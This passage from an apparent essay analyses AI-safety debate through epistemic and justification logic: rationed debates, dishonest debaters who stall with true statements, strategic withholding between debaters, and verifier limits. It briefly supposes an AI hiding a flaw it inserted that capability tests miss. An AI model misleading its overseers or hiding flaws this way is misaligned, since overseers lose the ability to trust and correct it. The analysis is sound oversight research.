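In world 110, the judge would know m if B had revealed the second bit. B's choice uses up the only remaining message, although it undoes nothing the judge has learned, in keeping with step 3 above. The same happens in all six worlds where the bits are not all equal. After hearing two true statements about the three bits, the judge is left with a probability of one half, the same as at the start.

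This judge considers only the bits, and it can do much better if it also considers why each debater chose the bit it revealed. The judge could announce this rule beforehand. If the two revealed bits are equal, they settle the matter. If A reveals a 1 and B a 0, the judge treats the bits as a circle, with the first following the third. It decides for B if B's bit comes directly after A's, and otherwise for A.

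Under this rule, the side that is right can win in all eight worlds. In world 110, A reveals the first bit. B's only 0 is the third bit, which does not come directly after the first, so A wins. In world 100, A's only 1 is the first bit, so B wins by answering with the second. The remaining mixed cases are rotations of these two.

If the judge knows that both debaters play well, it knows the answer at the end of the debate. When it hears that the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, it can exclude 101, because A would have revealed the third bit in that case. But if the bits are 110 and A carelessly reveals the second, B answers with the third and the judge decides for the wrong side, even though both statements were true. What the judge learns from the rule therefore depends on the debaters' skill as well as on the facts they reveal.

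Rationing also makes it harder to know *how* to convince a judge. In group announcement logic, as van Ditmarsch notes, a speaker can know that some announcement would achieve its goal without knowing which one. Suppose the bits are 110, the judge has privately seen one of the first two, and A may reveal only one bit. If A does not know which bit the judge has seen, it knows that revealing one of the first two would convince the judge, but it has to guess which. Without the ration, A would reveal both.

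### When revealing facts favours the truth

Kovařík and Carey's feature debate is a general version of this rationed game. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. There are infinitely many features, most of which may be irrelevant to the question, so a debater with nothing helpful to reveal can always reveal something useless. Each debater proposes an answer between 0 and 1, and the judge forms its own estimate at the end. A debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's estimate, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and that estimate.

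Kovařík and Carey assume a judge that can take in only 2N features and can check only one of them itself, but that has correct prior probabilities and updates them without error. The judge treats the features as if nobody had selected them, so it could not use the circle rule.

A debate of N rounds is always long enough when the answer depends on N features, but it can fail completely when the answer depends on N + 1. For example, the question may be whether features 1 to N + 1 are all 1, when they are. The honest debater needs to reveal every one of them but has only N turns, and its opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. If the features can take any value between 0 and 1, the judge's estimate stays at 0, although the right answer is 1. Only the worst case requires one round per relevant feature. Whether most of three bits are 1 depends on all three, but two rounds are enough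 because the side that is right can reveal two bits in its favour.

A different problem arises with parity questions, such as whether the number of 1s among the relevant features is odd. A judge who finds 0 and 1 equally likely for each feature gives "odd" a probability of one half until it knows every feature, so N rounds achieve nothing if there are N + 1 features. If the judge instead expects nearly every feature to be 0, it becomes confident that no more 1s are coming. Each newly revealed 1 then reverses its verdict and leaves it just as confident in the opposite answer. Someone who watched only the judge's confidence would wrongly think that the debate was going well.

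A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that would refute the true answer if a second fact did not cancel its effect. Both facts are unlikely in advance, so the judge had ignored the issue. After the first fact is revealed, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the second. Kovařík and Carey show that a question can contain many such pairs, and that one objection may take several turns to answer. A ban on lies would not prevent stalling, because all the statements used are true.

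In this model, the last speaker has an advantage, so under optimal play the judge's final estimate takes one of two values, depending on which debater speaks last. The debaters' best answers can lie anywhere between these values. If the two values differ by δ, the possible error in the answers is at least δ/2. A designer can therefore run a debate in both orders, and should distrust it if the two estimates differ a lot. Agreement between the two runs is weaker evidence, because the judge's estimate can be wrong in both orders, as it is for the conjunction question.

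Debate does much better when the features are independent pieces of evidence. The judge can add up their weights in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". Each debater reveals its strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. Suppose the judge starts at a probability of one half, A has evidence for "yes" with weights 2 and 1, and B has evidence for "no" with weights 1.5 and 0.2. After one round, the log-odds are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, a probability of 0.62. With all the evidence, they would be 1.3, a probability of 0.79. The error comes from what each side has not yet said, and it shrinks as the debate continues. This is a natural model for a list of pros and cons, but not for a mathematical proof, where a single wrong step can invalidate the rest.

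In another version of the model, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, so the debaters gradually narrow down which world is the actual one. If later features and later digits matter less and less, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L bounds how much the answer can vary. A judge can then get close to the right answer long before it could know that answer in the sense of K_J.

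### What the second debater adds

The debaters in these examples see all the features, but real models may know different things. Young represents each model's knowledge as a subspace of a vector space. Each output is a vector, and a model can produce only outputs in its own subspace. The judge scores an output by how far it points in a preferred direction w. Debate between two models can reach any output in the sum of their subspaces. Young compares debate with training a single model on its own feedback, under written principles.

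Let a be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and let η measure how much of w lies in directions that only the other model adds. The advantage of debate is then

Δ = √(a² + η²) − a.

If a is 0.8 and η is 0.1, debate adds only about 0.006. If η is 0.6, it adds 0.2. So when the models know nearly the same things, debate adds very little. Young distinguishes three regimes:

- Shared knowledge: η is 0, and debate does no better than one model.
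- One-sided private knowledge: one debater knows of a better output and the other does not.
- Compositional private knowledge: the best output requires something from each model.

The second regime is problematic because if only one model had relevant private knowledge, it could reach the joint score alone, and Δ, which compares debate with the *better* model, would be 0. In Young's example of this regime, each model contributes a direction that the other lacks. If knowledge were truly one-sided, debate could still help an overseer who does not know which model to consult, but Δ does not measure that benefit.

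Young's negative result concerns the third regime. Each debater can either contribute openly or argue strategically for its own side, and B sees A's choice before making its own. For example, the joint output might be worth 10 if both contribute, 6 if both argue strategically and 2 if they do different things. Each debater receives the value of the joint output, plus a bonus λ if it argues strategically. With λ = 5, B would respond to an open contribution with another, because it would receive 10 rather than 2 + 5 = 7. But A does better by arguing strategically, because B then does the same and each receives 6 + 5 = 11, although the joint output is worth only 6. In general, cooperation fails once λ exceeds the difference between the joint output when both contribute and when both argue strategically, which here is 10 − 6 = 4.

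This resembles distributed knowledge, which also goes beyond what each member knows when the members know different things, and adds nothing when they know the same things. The logic in *Epistemic Skills* (Liang and Wáng, 2024) is a closer match. In its models, agents have sets of skills for telling worlds apart, and a group has distributed knowledge of whatever one agent with all the members' skills would know. If A's skill is to read the first bit and B's is to read the second, an agent with both skills knows m at 110.

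Distributed knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known in this sense, while Young's model doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring output is true. Distributed knowledge is also defined as what the group *would* know after pooling everything, which doesn't imply that its members will do so, and Young's bonus λ gives them a reason not to. But when announcements are truthful, a single candid speaker who knows φ can inform the judge whether or not the other speaker cooperates.

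Young assumes that the judge scores every output perfectly. Nobody can deceive or confuse such a judge, so an opponent has no errors to point out, and rivalry between the debaters can only do harm. Young concludes that debate between two copies of the same model has no advantage, although Irving and colleagues recommended using copies as an easy way to match the debaters' abilities. The conclusion holds for a judge who needs only more information. But a judge who cannot find the flaw in an argument might still gain from a second copy that has a motive to point it out, even if both copies know exactly the same things.

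## Evidence the judge can check

A judge has to examine an argument to find its flaw. The operator K cannot describe this, because a formula such as K_J m cannot include the judge's reasons. *Justification logic* adds justification terms, which name pieces of evidence. The formula t:φ means that t is evidence for φ.

The first such logic was Sergei Artemov's *Logic of Proofs*, which solved a problem that Kurt Gödel had left open. In 1933 Gödel wrote down principles for an operator □, read as "it is provable that". One was □F → F, meaning that whatever is provable is true. He noticed that provability in a formal system of arithmetic does not obey all these principles. Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, recounts that Gödel gave a lecture in 1938 suggesting a remedy, replacing "F is provable" with "t is a proof of F". The lecture was not published until 1995, and by then Artemov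 had worked out the logic independently.

### Three operations on evidence

Terms contain variables (x, y, z), which stand for any evidence, and constants (a, b, c), which stand for proofs of axioms. Three operations combine them into longer terms.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Application: t:(F → G) → (s:F → (t·s):G) | If t is evidence for "if F then G" and s is evidence for F, then t·s is evidence for G. |
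| Sum: s:F → (s+t):F, and t:F → (s+t):F | Two pieces of evidence together support everything that either supports alone. |
| Proof checker: t:F → !t:(t:F) | If t is evidence for F, then !t, the result of checking t, is evidence that it is. |
| Reflection: t:F → F | Evidence is factive: if t is evidence for F, then F is true. |

The logic also contains ordinary propositional logic, and a rule that gives every axiom a constant as its proof.

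Suppose that the judge in the three-bit game has evidence x for p, "the first bit is 1", and evidence y for q, "the second bit is 1". It wants evidence for m, "most bits are 1". The formula p → (q → m) follows from the definition of m by propositional logic alone, so let c be a proof of it. The judge can then build a term for m:

1. c:(p → (q → m)), a truth of logic.
2. x:p, given.
3. (c·x):(q → m), by application from 1 and 2.
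4. y:q, given.
5. ((c·x)·y):m, by application from 3 and 4.

The term (c·x)·y records the whole argument, so anyone who reads it can see that the case for m rests on x, y and one truth of logic. By the proof-checker axiom, !((c·x)·y) is evidence for line 5 itself.

The sum is useful when somebody knows that one of two arguments is good but not which one. In Artemov's example, either x is evidence for A or y is evidence for B. The single term a·!x + b·y supports "x is evidence for A, or B is true" in both cases.

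Artemov also proved that the Logic of Proofs matches Gödel's principles exactly. Replacing every term in one of its theorems with □ gives a theorem of Gödel's system, S4. In the other direction, an algorithm can replace each □ in a theorem of S4 with a suitable term. S4 has the same principles as K except negative introspection, so each of its theorems about what a judge knows has a version with explicit evidence. But the algorithm needs a derivation of the theorem to find the terms, and a weak judge may be unable to produce one.

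### Evidence in possible worlds

Melvin Fitting combined justification terms with possible worlds. A Fitting model has worlds and links, like the models for K, and also an *evidence function*, which lists the formulas that each term is admissible evidence for at each world. The formula t:F is true at a world w if and only if:

- t is admissible evidence for F at w, and
- F is true at every world to which w has a link.

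The evidence function has to respect the three operations. For example, if s is admissible for "if F then G" and t for F, then s·t must be admissible for G. Evidence admissible at one world must also be admissible at every world linked from it.

The first condition helps with the problem of logical omniscience. The formula t:φ is false if the evidence function does not list φ for t, even if φ is true in every possible world. The model can therefore describe a verifier that has no evidence for a truth of arithmetic, even though the verifier counts as knowing it under K. Artemov reports that he and Roman Kuznets proved that evidence-based knowledge is not logically omniscient, given common assumptions in complexity theory.

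The second condition matters when a debater lies. Suppose the bits are 100 and A offers y as evidence that the second bit is 1. If y is admissible for this false claim, then (c·x)·y is admissible for m, because the evidence function respects application. But ((c·x)·y):m is false, since m is false. A judge who inspects the term will find both uses of application correct, but this does not tell it whether y is good evidence.

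Kramer objects that this semantics largely restates the axioms as conditions on the evidence function, without explaining what it means for t to prove F. The objection is fair, but Artemov's logic also has an interpretation in arithmetic that does explain this.

### "Some proof exists" and "here is the proof"

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Because we can code proofs as numbers, PA can express two different statements about a formula F:

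- Proof(n, F): the number n codes a proof of F from the axioms of PA.
- Provable(F): there is some number n such that Proof(n, F).

A computer can decide whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof of F by checking it line by line. There is no such test for whether F has a proof at all, since a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. In the arithmetical interpretation, t:F means that the proof t stands for proves F, so a computer can check it. Artemov proved that a formula is a theorem of the Logic of Proofs if and only if Peano arithmetic proves it under every such interpretation.

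For each particular number n, PA proves the reflection principle Proof(n, F) → F. There are two cases:

- If n codes a proof of F, then PA proves F and therefore also proves "if Proof(n, F), then F".
- If n does not code a proof of F, then PA can establish this by calculation, and a conditional with a false first half is true.

For Provable(F), the situation is very different. *Löb's theorem* states that if PA proves Provable(F) → F, then PA proves F. PA can therefore prove that the provability of F guarantees its truth only when it can prove F anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes PA (and whose axioms a computer can list) proves its own consistency:

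1. Suppose PA proves Provable(F) → F.
2. Add ¬F to the axioms. The enlarged theory proves that F is not provable in PA.
3. F is unprovable in PA exactly if PA together with ¬F is consistent, and PA can prove this equivalence. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. So ¬F contradicts the axioms of PA, which means that PA proves F.

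PA can prove reflection for every particular n but not for "some n". If F is unprovable, PA can prove that 0 is not a proof of F, that 1 is not, and so on, but it cannot combine these infinitely many results into a proof that no number is. Artemov explains this with *nonstandard numbers*, which obey the axioms of PA but come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms of PA do not rule out that the n in "there is some n" is one of these, which would not code an actual proof.

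The two notions also differ in what PA can disprove. If t is not a proof of F, PA can prove that it is not. But if F is unprovable, PA cannot prove that F is unprovable, because doing so would prove PA's own consistency. A judge can therefore reject a bad proof without being able to show that no good one exists.

In *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, Nogina (2014) studies a logic that contains both t:F and □F, with □ read as formal provability. One of its principles is t:□F → F, so an explicit proof *that F is provable* does guarantee F. In arithmetic, a search through all possible proofs will then find a proof of F, but it may take far more time than a weak judge has.

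### Trusting a stronger reasoner

Artemov writes about mathematics, not oversight, but we can apply these results to a judge that reasons in PA. Suppose the prover uses the same axioms, is stronger only because it can search for longer, and reports that it has proved F. The judge would like to prove in advance that any claim the prover reports proving is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for claims that it could in principle prove without the prover. If the prover sends the proof, the judge can check it and accept F on its own axioms, without needing such a guarantee.

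Even if the prover has additional axioms, the judge still cannot show that everything the prover proves is true. PA can prove that every proof in PA is also a proof in the stronger system. So if PA could show that a proof of F in the stronger system guarantees F, it could show the same for a proof of F in PA, and by Löb's theorem PA would already prove F.

In this case, seeing the proof may not help either. Suppose the prover's only additional axiom is "PA is consistent". The prover can then prove this in one line, by stating the axiom. The judge can check that the proof is correct in the prover's system, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot derive the conclusion from its own axioms (assuming they are consistent). An explicit proof helps a judge that could not find the argument itself, but it does not resolve a disagreement about what to assume.

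It can still be rational to trust a stronger reasoner. The judge can adopt "whatever PA proves is true" as a new axiom, which most mathematicians would accept, but the resulting theory has the same limitation about its own proofs. The judge could also rely on the prover's track record, although that is a different kind of evidence from a proof.

### Checking another agent's evidence

Artemov's logic doesn't distinguish the prover's evidence from the verifier's. Yavorskaya's *Multi-agent Explicit Knowledge* gives each of two agents its own terms for evidence. Here t:_P φ means that t is the prover's evidence for φ, and t:_V φ means that t is the verifier's. In the basic version, the agents share the axioms but do not communicate. Each can prove any formula that the other can prove without special assumptions. But if the prover has some unspecified evidence for a claim, the verifier has no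 general way to turn it into evidence of its own.

To let the verifier check the prover's evidence, Yavorskaya adds an operation, written here as check(t), with the axiom

t:_P φ → check(t):_V (t:_P φ).

If t is the prover's evidence for φ, then checking t gives the verifier evidence *that t is the prover's evidence for φ*. To obtain evidence for φ itself, the verifier needs two more steps:

1. t:_P φ, given.
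2. check(t):_V (t:_P φ), by Yavorskaya's axiom.
3. c:_V (t:_P φ → φ), because reflection for the prover's evidence is an axiom and the verifier has a constant for it.
4. (c·check(t)):_V φ, by application.

Line 3 is the step that requires trusting the prover. In Yavorskaya's logic, both agents have evidence that the prover's evidence is factive. A verifier in PA can justify line 3 for a particular proof in PA, as shown above. If the prover is an AI system whose "evidence" is a persuasive essay, the verifier may check that the essay is the system's case for φ, but line 3 will be unjustified.

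Yavorskaya also considers an operation that converts the prover's evidence for φ directly into the verifier's. The four steps above show how to get conversion from checking. We can also get checking from conversion if the prover checks its own evidence t to produce !t and the verifier then converts !t.

Lehnherr and colleagues compare Yavorskaya's axiom to the complexity class NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a *certificate* of polynomial length that a verifier can check in polynomial time without tossing coins. One example is deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian tour. The prover sends a proposed tour t, and the verifier checks that it visits every point exactly once and uses only the graph's connections. Here line 3 needs no trust in the prover, because any t that passes this check is a tour.

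The match is not exact, since Yavorskaya's axiom does not limit the length of t or the computation needed to check it. It also does not require the prover to *send* t, so check(t) is evidence for the verifier as soon as the prover has evidence t. After a randomised protocol, the verifier may have no certificate, which is why Lehnherr and colleagues add probabilities to their logic.

Some facts about the evidence may also have to be common knowledge among everyone at the debate, including the audience. *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (2010) extends Yavorskaya's basic logic with terms for such shared evidence, without changing which of the original formulas are theorems.

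### Evidence that has to arrive

Kramer's logic is about sending and receiving evidence. It distinguishes knowing a *message*, such as the plaintext of an encrypted file, from knowing *that* something is true. The rest of this section uses "has" for the first kind of knowledge. An agent has the messages it has received and any others it can make from them. It can join messages and take them apart, sign them and read messages that others have signed, but it cannot guess messages or forge signatures.

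Kramer then defines proof by its effect on whoever has it. Leaving aside other reviewers, a message M is a proof of φ to an agent a if the following holds in every state where a has all its present messages and possibly more:

If a has M, then a knows φ.

Kramer writes this as M:φ, with labels for the agent and for the community that can review the proof. Under one axiom, if M proves φ to agent a, then a copy of M signed by a proves to the other reviewers that a has M and that M proves φ to a.

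An agent can know something without having a proof it can pass on. Someone who saw an event may know what happened but have nothing that would convince a judge who wasn't there. Kramer uses this case to argue against defining knowledge in terms of proof. Similarly, an AI debater might know the right answer but have no evidence that a judge could use.

In Kramer's version of reflection, φ is true if M proves φ to an agent a *and a has M*. Kramer argues that Artemov's version, t:F → F, which lacks the second condition, is false when agents exchange messages. The counterexample is the claim "the judge has M". If the judge had M, it would know that it had M, so by Kramer's definition M proves the claim to the judge. But if nobody has sent M to the judge, the claim is false.

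The claim in this counterexample is about the message itself, but the same thing can happen with an ordinary fact. Suppose everyone knows that an inspector signs the statement "most bits are 1" only if it is true. Anyone with the signed statement would know m, so the signed statement is a proof of m in Kramer's sense. If the bits are 100, m is false and the inspector never signs the statement, but the signed statement is still a proof of m in this sense.

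The objection does not show that Artemov's axiom is wrong, because the colon has different meanings in the two logics. In Kramer's, M:φ describes what M would do for somebody who had it. In Artemov's, t:F means that t is a proof of F. We saw that arithmetic proves reflection for each such t, and the truth of F in arithmetic doesn't depend on who has the proof. Kramer also shows that Artemov's axioms hold in a special case of the newer logic, where a single agent has every message and the extra condition is therefore always met. The objection does apply to anyone who takes Artemov's axiom and reads t:F as "t would convince the judge". A debate designer who shows that a proof would convince the judge has not shown that the claim is true, or that anyone can produce the proof.

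Kramer's logic is also seriously limited, because its agents have unlimited resources for reasoning. They know every truth of logic, so any message counts as a proof of any such truth, and even "hello" proves the most difficult theorem of propositional logic. When t proves "if φ then ψ" and s proves φ, Artemov's application axiom combines them into a new term t·s, which records the inference. In Kramer's logic, if M proves both statements, then M alone proves ψ, so no new term records the inference.

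Kramer also derives that if M is not a proof of φ to an agent, this is common knowledge among the reviewers. This result is very strong because a weak judge's whole difficulty may be that it cannot tell whether an argument is a proof. In the later *Logic of Intuitionistic Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Perfect Knowledge Transfer)* (2018), Kramer again assumes unlimited resources and leaves agents limited to polynomial time for future work.

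The later paper adds a stronger kind of proof, which Kramer calls *disjunctive*. A disjunctive proof of "φ or ψ" also establishes at least one of φ and ψ on its own. This would matter to a judge who is told that step 3 or step 7 of an argument is wrong, because an ordinary proof of that claim can leave open which step it is.

### Evidence that later information can defeat

In Artemov's logic, adding evidence never removes support, since by the sum axiom s+t supports whatever s supports. Kramer's basic definition similarly requires that a proof keep its effect whatever else the agent receives. Kramer also describes *instant* proofs, which need to have their effect only when they are received. A signed log can prove to a judge that a system has behaved correctly so far, but the system may misbehave afterwards.

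Most evidence in a debate is weaker still, because it can be misleading from the start. Kramer formalises an example from Edmund Gettier in which Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, but it hardly seems to be knowledge. Kramer shows that if Smith's evidence were a proof, Jones would get the job, so the case could not arise. The example is therefore not a problem for Kramer's logic, but this doesn't help a judge whose evidence is fallible.

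Baltag, Renne and Smets examine how fallible and conclusive evidence relate in *The Logic of Justified Belief, Explicit Knowledge, and Conclusive Evidence* (2014). A simple illustration, which is not their system, combines justification terms with the plausibility ranking that Baltag and Smets used earlier. In this illustration, t justifies the judge's belief in φ if t is admissible evidence for φ and φ is true in all the worlds the judge finds most plausible. Such a belief can be false, or it can be true by luck, as in Gettier's example.

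Suppose the bits are 101. The judge starts with no opinion and considers each report more likely to be honest than not.

1. A says, truthfully, that the first bit is 1 and then, falsely, that the second is 1. Let x and y be these two reports. The judge finds 110 and 111 most plausible and believes m on the evidence (c·x)·y. Its belief is true, but only because of the third bit, which nobody has mentioned.
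2. B shows the judge that the second bit is 0. The most plausible worlds are now 100 and 101, so the judge gives up its belief in m.
3. A says that the third bit is 1. Call this report z, and let d be a proof that if the first and third bits are 1, most bits are. The judge now finds 101 most plausible and believes m again, on the evidence (d·x)·z.

In step 2, B's objection is true and relevant, but it makes the judge abandon its true belief in m. That belief was not *safe* in Baltag and Smets's sense, because m is false at world 100, which the judge then found just as plausible as the actual world. After step 3, the judge finds no other world as plausible as the actual one. Its belief in m is now safe, so no further truth about the bits could make the judge give it up.

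The judge can also use the terms to see which conclusions to reconsider. When B refutes y, every conclusion whose term depends on y loses that support, while x is unaffected. If A had offered z at the beginning, the judge's evidence for m would have been ((c·x)·y) + ((d·x)·z). B's objection would then have removed only the left half of the sum, and the judge could have kept believing m.

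## What a verifier with limited computing power can know

In K, a judge is logically omniscient, so it knows the prime factors of every number it sees, even a 600-digit number that may be too hard for any computer to factor. It therefore learns nothing when a prover tells it that 8051 = 83 × 97.

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, connect this problem with two principles that nearly every logic of knowledge contains:

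- Distribution: K_J(φ → ψ) → (K_J φ → K_J ψ).
- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem of the logic, then so is K_J φ.

Distribution requires the judge to take only a single step of reasoning, which any rational agent can do. But even the longest proof consists of such steps, so the judge knows the conclusion of every proof. Artemov and Kuznets show that restricting necessitation to the axioms doesn't help, because the same theorems still follow, just with longer proofs.

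In one of their examples, the rules of chess determine which strategies never lose, so a logically omniscient player would have one. K therefore can't explain why many adults play tic-tac-toe perfectly but nobody plays chess perfectly.

*Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) compares two messages that Alice, who has unlimited computing power, might send to Bob, who is limited to polynomial time. If she sends the prime factors of a number he already has, he gains no information, because the number determines its factors, but he can now do new things, such as extract square roots modulo that number. If she sends a random string of n bits, he gains n bits of information but no computing ability, since he could have tossed the coins himself. K tracks information, so it counts the random string as new knowledge but not the factors.

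K cannot be used to express the problem of oversight for claims of pure mathematics. If φ is such a claim, K_P φ and K_J φ are either both true or both false, so "the prover knows φ and the judge does not" is a contradiction. The same holds for whether a program has a bug, if the judge has the full text of the program and the bug depends on nothing else.

Logicians have tried to repair K by adding a filter. In some versions the agent knows only sentences on a given list, in others it knows only sentences it is aware of, and in others it can consider contradictory worlds possible. Artemov and Kuznets object that a strict filter tends to produce an agent that fails to draw trivial conclusions, and that the conditions that restore its rationality tend to make it omniscient again.

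### An algorithm that may answer "?"

Cryptographers encountered the problem when they designed protocols for a prover to show that it knows something, such as a password. Feige, Fiat and Shamir, who helped develop them, remarked that "a-priori it is not clear what proofs of knowledge actually prove". Fischer and Zuck (1987) quote the remark in *Relative Knowledge and Belief* and offer a definition.

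Their agents have views, as in Halpern and Moses's model. A function f gives each state of the system a set of acceptable values. For "a prime factor of the number", the acceptable values at a state with the number 8051 are 83 and 97. The definition then has two parts:

- A polynomial-time machine M is a *knowledge generator* for f and an agent if, in every state of the system, M takes the agent's view as input and outputs either an acceptable value of f or "?".
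- The agent knows f *relative to M* at a state if M is such a generator and outputs something other than "?" there.

A fact φ counts as a function that has one acceptable value, "true", in states where φ is true and no acceptable value in states where φ is false. M may therefore output "?" in any state, but it may never output "true" where φ is false.

Suppose a machine tries every divisor from 2 to 1000 and outputs the first one that divides the input, or "?" if none does. Relative to this machine, a judge who sees 8051 knows a prime factor, but a judge who sees the product of two 300-digit primes does not. A prover then sends the second judge the two primes. A second machine checks that the numbers in the message are prime and that their product is the number the judge saw. It outputs "?" before the message arrives and a factor afterwards. The judge now knows a factor relative to the second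 machine, although the message has not ruled out any possible worlds.

Relative knowledge implies ordinary knowledge. The proof is short:

1. Suppose M outputs the value v at the actual state.
2. M reads only the agent's view, so it outputs v at every state the agent cannot tell from this one.
3. M is correct in every state, so v is acceptable at all of those states.
4. If f stands for a fact φ, then φ is true at all of them, which is what K φ means.

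The converse fails if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, because everyone who sees a large number implicitly knows its factors, but no polynomial-time machine can find them in general.

Fischer and Zuck use functions because knowing a value is different from knowing a collection of facts. The square roots of 4 modulo 15 are 2, 7, 8 and 13, or 0010, 0111, 1000 and 1101 in binary. Somebody could know one digit from some root for each position and still not know a root. For example, the first digit of 8 followed by the last three digits of 7 gives 1111, or 15, which is not a root. Functions also behave differently when one agent knows about another's knowledge. If the judge knows that A knows *that* m is true, the judge also knows that m is true. But in the three-bit game, the judge can know that A knows *the value* of the first bit without knowing the value.

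### Knowledge by accident

The definition also covers agents who happen to have an answer they could not have worked out. Suppose the prover has a number s on a secret tape. A machine squares s and takes the remainder modulo n. It outputs s if the remainder equals a given number y, and "?" otherwise. With n = 8051 and s = 100, the remainder is 1949. Relative to this machine, the prover knows a square root of 1949 and of no other y. Fischer and Zuck call this *accidental* knowledge. They suggest that it may be essentially what a prover shows in such a protocol, since with a realistically large n the prover might be unable to compute the square root of a number someone else picked.

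Accidental knowledge matters for oversight too. A programmer who hides a flaw in a program knows where it is, even if they could never find a similar flaw in somebody else's code. An AI system might likewise know about a flaw because it inserted the flaw itself, and tests of its general skill at finding flaws would not reveal that knowledge.

Relative knowledge also shows how running time can add up over a long argument. Suppose M is a generator for φ → ψ and M′ is one for φ. A machine that runs both and outputs "true" only if both do is then a generator for ψ, and its running time is roughly the sum of theirs. An agent that knows both premises can therefore know the conclusion, but relative to a slower machine. Justification terms grow in the same way when application combines them. A long chain of such steps may exceed the judge's time limit.

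Fischer and Zuck also let M toss coins. M must still be right whenever it answers, and the agent knows f "with confidence α" if the probability of an answer is at least α. Such an agent can lack positive introspection, meaning that it may know f without knowing that it knows, because it may be unable to compute whether the probability reaches α when the two are extremely close. Fischer and Zuck do not regard this as a serious defect, because they use the logic to reason about limited agents from outside. They then allow M a small probability of error, which turns knowledge into belief, and use this notion of belief to describe a verifier that has seen a proof that somebody knows a square root.

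### Must the judge recognise its own ignorance?

Yoram Moses had proposed a stricter condition. According to Fischer and Zuck, an agent has feasible knowledge of φ in Moses's sense only if an efficient algorithm can decide whether K φ holds from any view the agent might have, without ever outputting "?". This condition suits protocols in which a processor must do one thing if it knows φ and another if it doesn't.

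Fischer and Zuck express the condition in their framework as knowing the truth value of φ relative to a machine that always answers. This works if the agent's view determines whether φ is true. But if φ is about a hidden bit, an algorithm can easily establish that the agent doesn't know φ, while no algorithm could compute φ itself from the view. The machine therefore has to compute the truth value of K φ instead.

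The condition is too strict for a verifier that relies on a prover. Suppose a graph has a Hamiltonian tour, and the verifier's procedure checks any tour it receives. The table shows when the verifier counts as knowing that a tour exists.

| Notion of knowledge | Before the prover sends a tour | After |
|---|---|---|
| K | yes | yes |
| Relative to the checking procedure | no | yes |
| Moses's condition, if P ≠ NP | no | no |

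K φ holds here exactly when the graph has a tour. An algorithm that decided this from every view, including views that contain no tour, would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The verifier therefore fails Moses's condition even when its view contains a correct tour. The prover's message has an effect only in the middle row.

Moses acknowledged that cryptography would require functions and probability. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Tuttle, 1988) added probability to the approach. According to *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009), the 1988 paper used a notion called *practical knowledge* to define interactive proofs. Some notion of this kind is necessary because the verifier in an interactive proof may accept a false claim with small probability, so its procedure is not a knowledge generator in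 the strict sense.

### Judges who carry their own algorithm

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, separate what an agent has seen from how it reasons. An agent's local state consists of data and an algorithm. The algorithm takes a formula and the data as input, and outputs one of three answers:

- "Yes": the agent knows the formula.
- "No": the agent does not know it, which is different from knowing that it is false.
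- "?": the agent cannot compute whether it knows it.

X_J φ means that the judge's algorithm outputs "Yes" for φ. In blackjack, an expert may have better data than a novice because they remember cards from earlier rounds, but even with the same data the expert may have a better algorithm. Judges can differ in the same two ways, since a judge can get better data from more transcript and a better algorithm from training.

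The algorithm may make mistakes, so X_J φ by itself expresses only belief. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm *sound* if it outputs "Yes" only when K_J φ is true and "No" only when K_J φ is false. They call it *complete* if it never outputs "?". They associate soundness with rationality and completeness with expertise, since an algorithm that always outputs "?" is perfectly sound and of no use to anybody. (This "soundness" concerns the judge's algorithm, whereas the soundness of an interactive proof concerns a whole protocol.)

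A procedure can be sound and fast if it doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a database stores some formulas of propositional logic and has to report whether another formula follows from them. Computer scientists don't expect any polynomial-time algorithm to always get this right. The logician Hector Levesque devised a weaker test that runs in polynomial time on formulas in a standard form. It misses some consequences, but it never reports that a formula follows when it doesn't.

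Engineers often have such tests in mind when they talk about knowledge. Suppose a sender is waiting for a packet to be acknowledged and receives a message from a third processor that could only have been sent if the packet had arrived. By the definition of K, the sender knows that the packet arrived, but its program doesn't check for such messages and keeps sending the packet until the acknowledgement comes.

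Halpern and colleagues argue that a judge has a way of finding out whether it knows φ only if it knows which algorithm to use. A correct algorithm always exists, because the judge either knows φ or doesn't, so either "always Yes" or "always No" gives the right answer, but the judge may not know which. They therefore make the algorithm part of the judge's state.

That excludes an algorithm that always outputs "Yes", because a sound algorithm cannot output "Yes" for both φ and ¬φ. But it doesn't exclude an algorithm that is right by luck. If φ is a true mathematical claim, an algorithm that outputs "Yes" for φ and "?" for everything else is sound, even if the judge has no reason to accept φ. Fischer and Zuck's definition has the same gap, since a machine that prints "true" without reading the view is a knowledge generator for a single true claim. To exclude such machines, the system must include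 states in which the judge faces similar but false claims, so that M has to distinguish true claims from false ones.

### How long is the proof?

Artemov and Kuznets test whether a logic of knowledge accounts for the work of acquiring knowledge. They do not give the judge an algorithm. A logic passes the weak test if, for every theorem of the form "F is known", F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that theorem. It passes the strong test if a polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F from any such theorem.

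Two theorems illustrate the difference. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state, but stating it didn't help anyone know that it was true. For the Four Colour Theorem, the proof assistant Coq produced a term from which a computer can reconstruct and check the whole proof, though a person probably could not.

Ordinary logics of knowledge fail even the weak test, given a common assumption in complexity theory:

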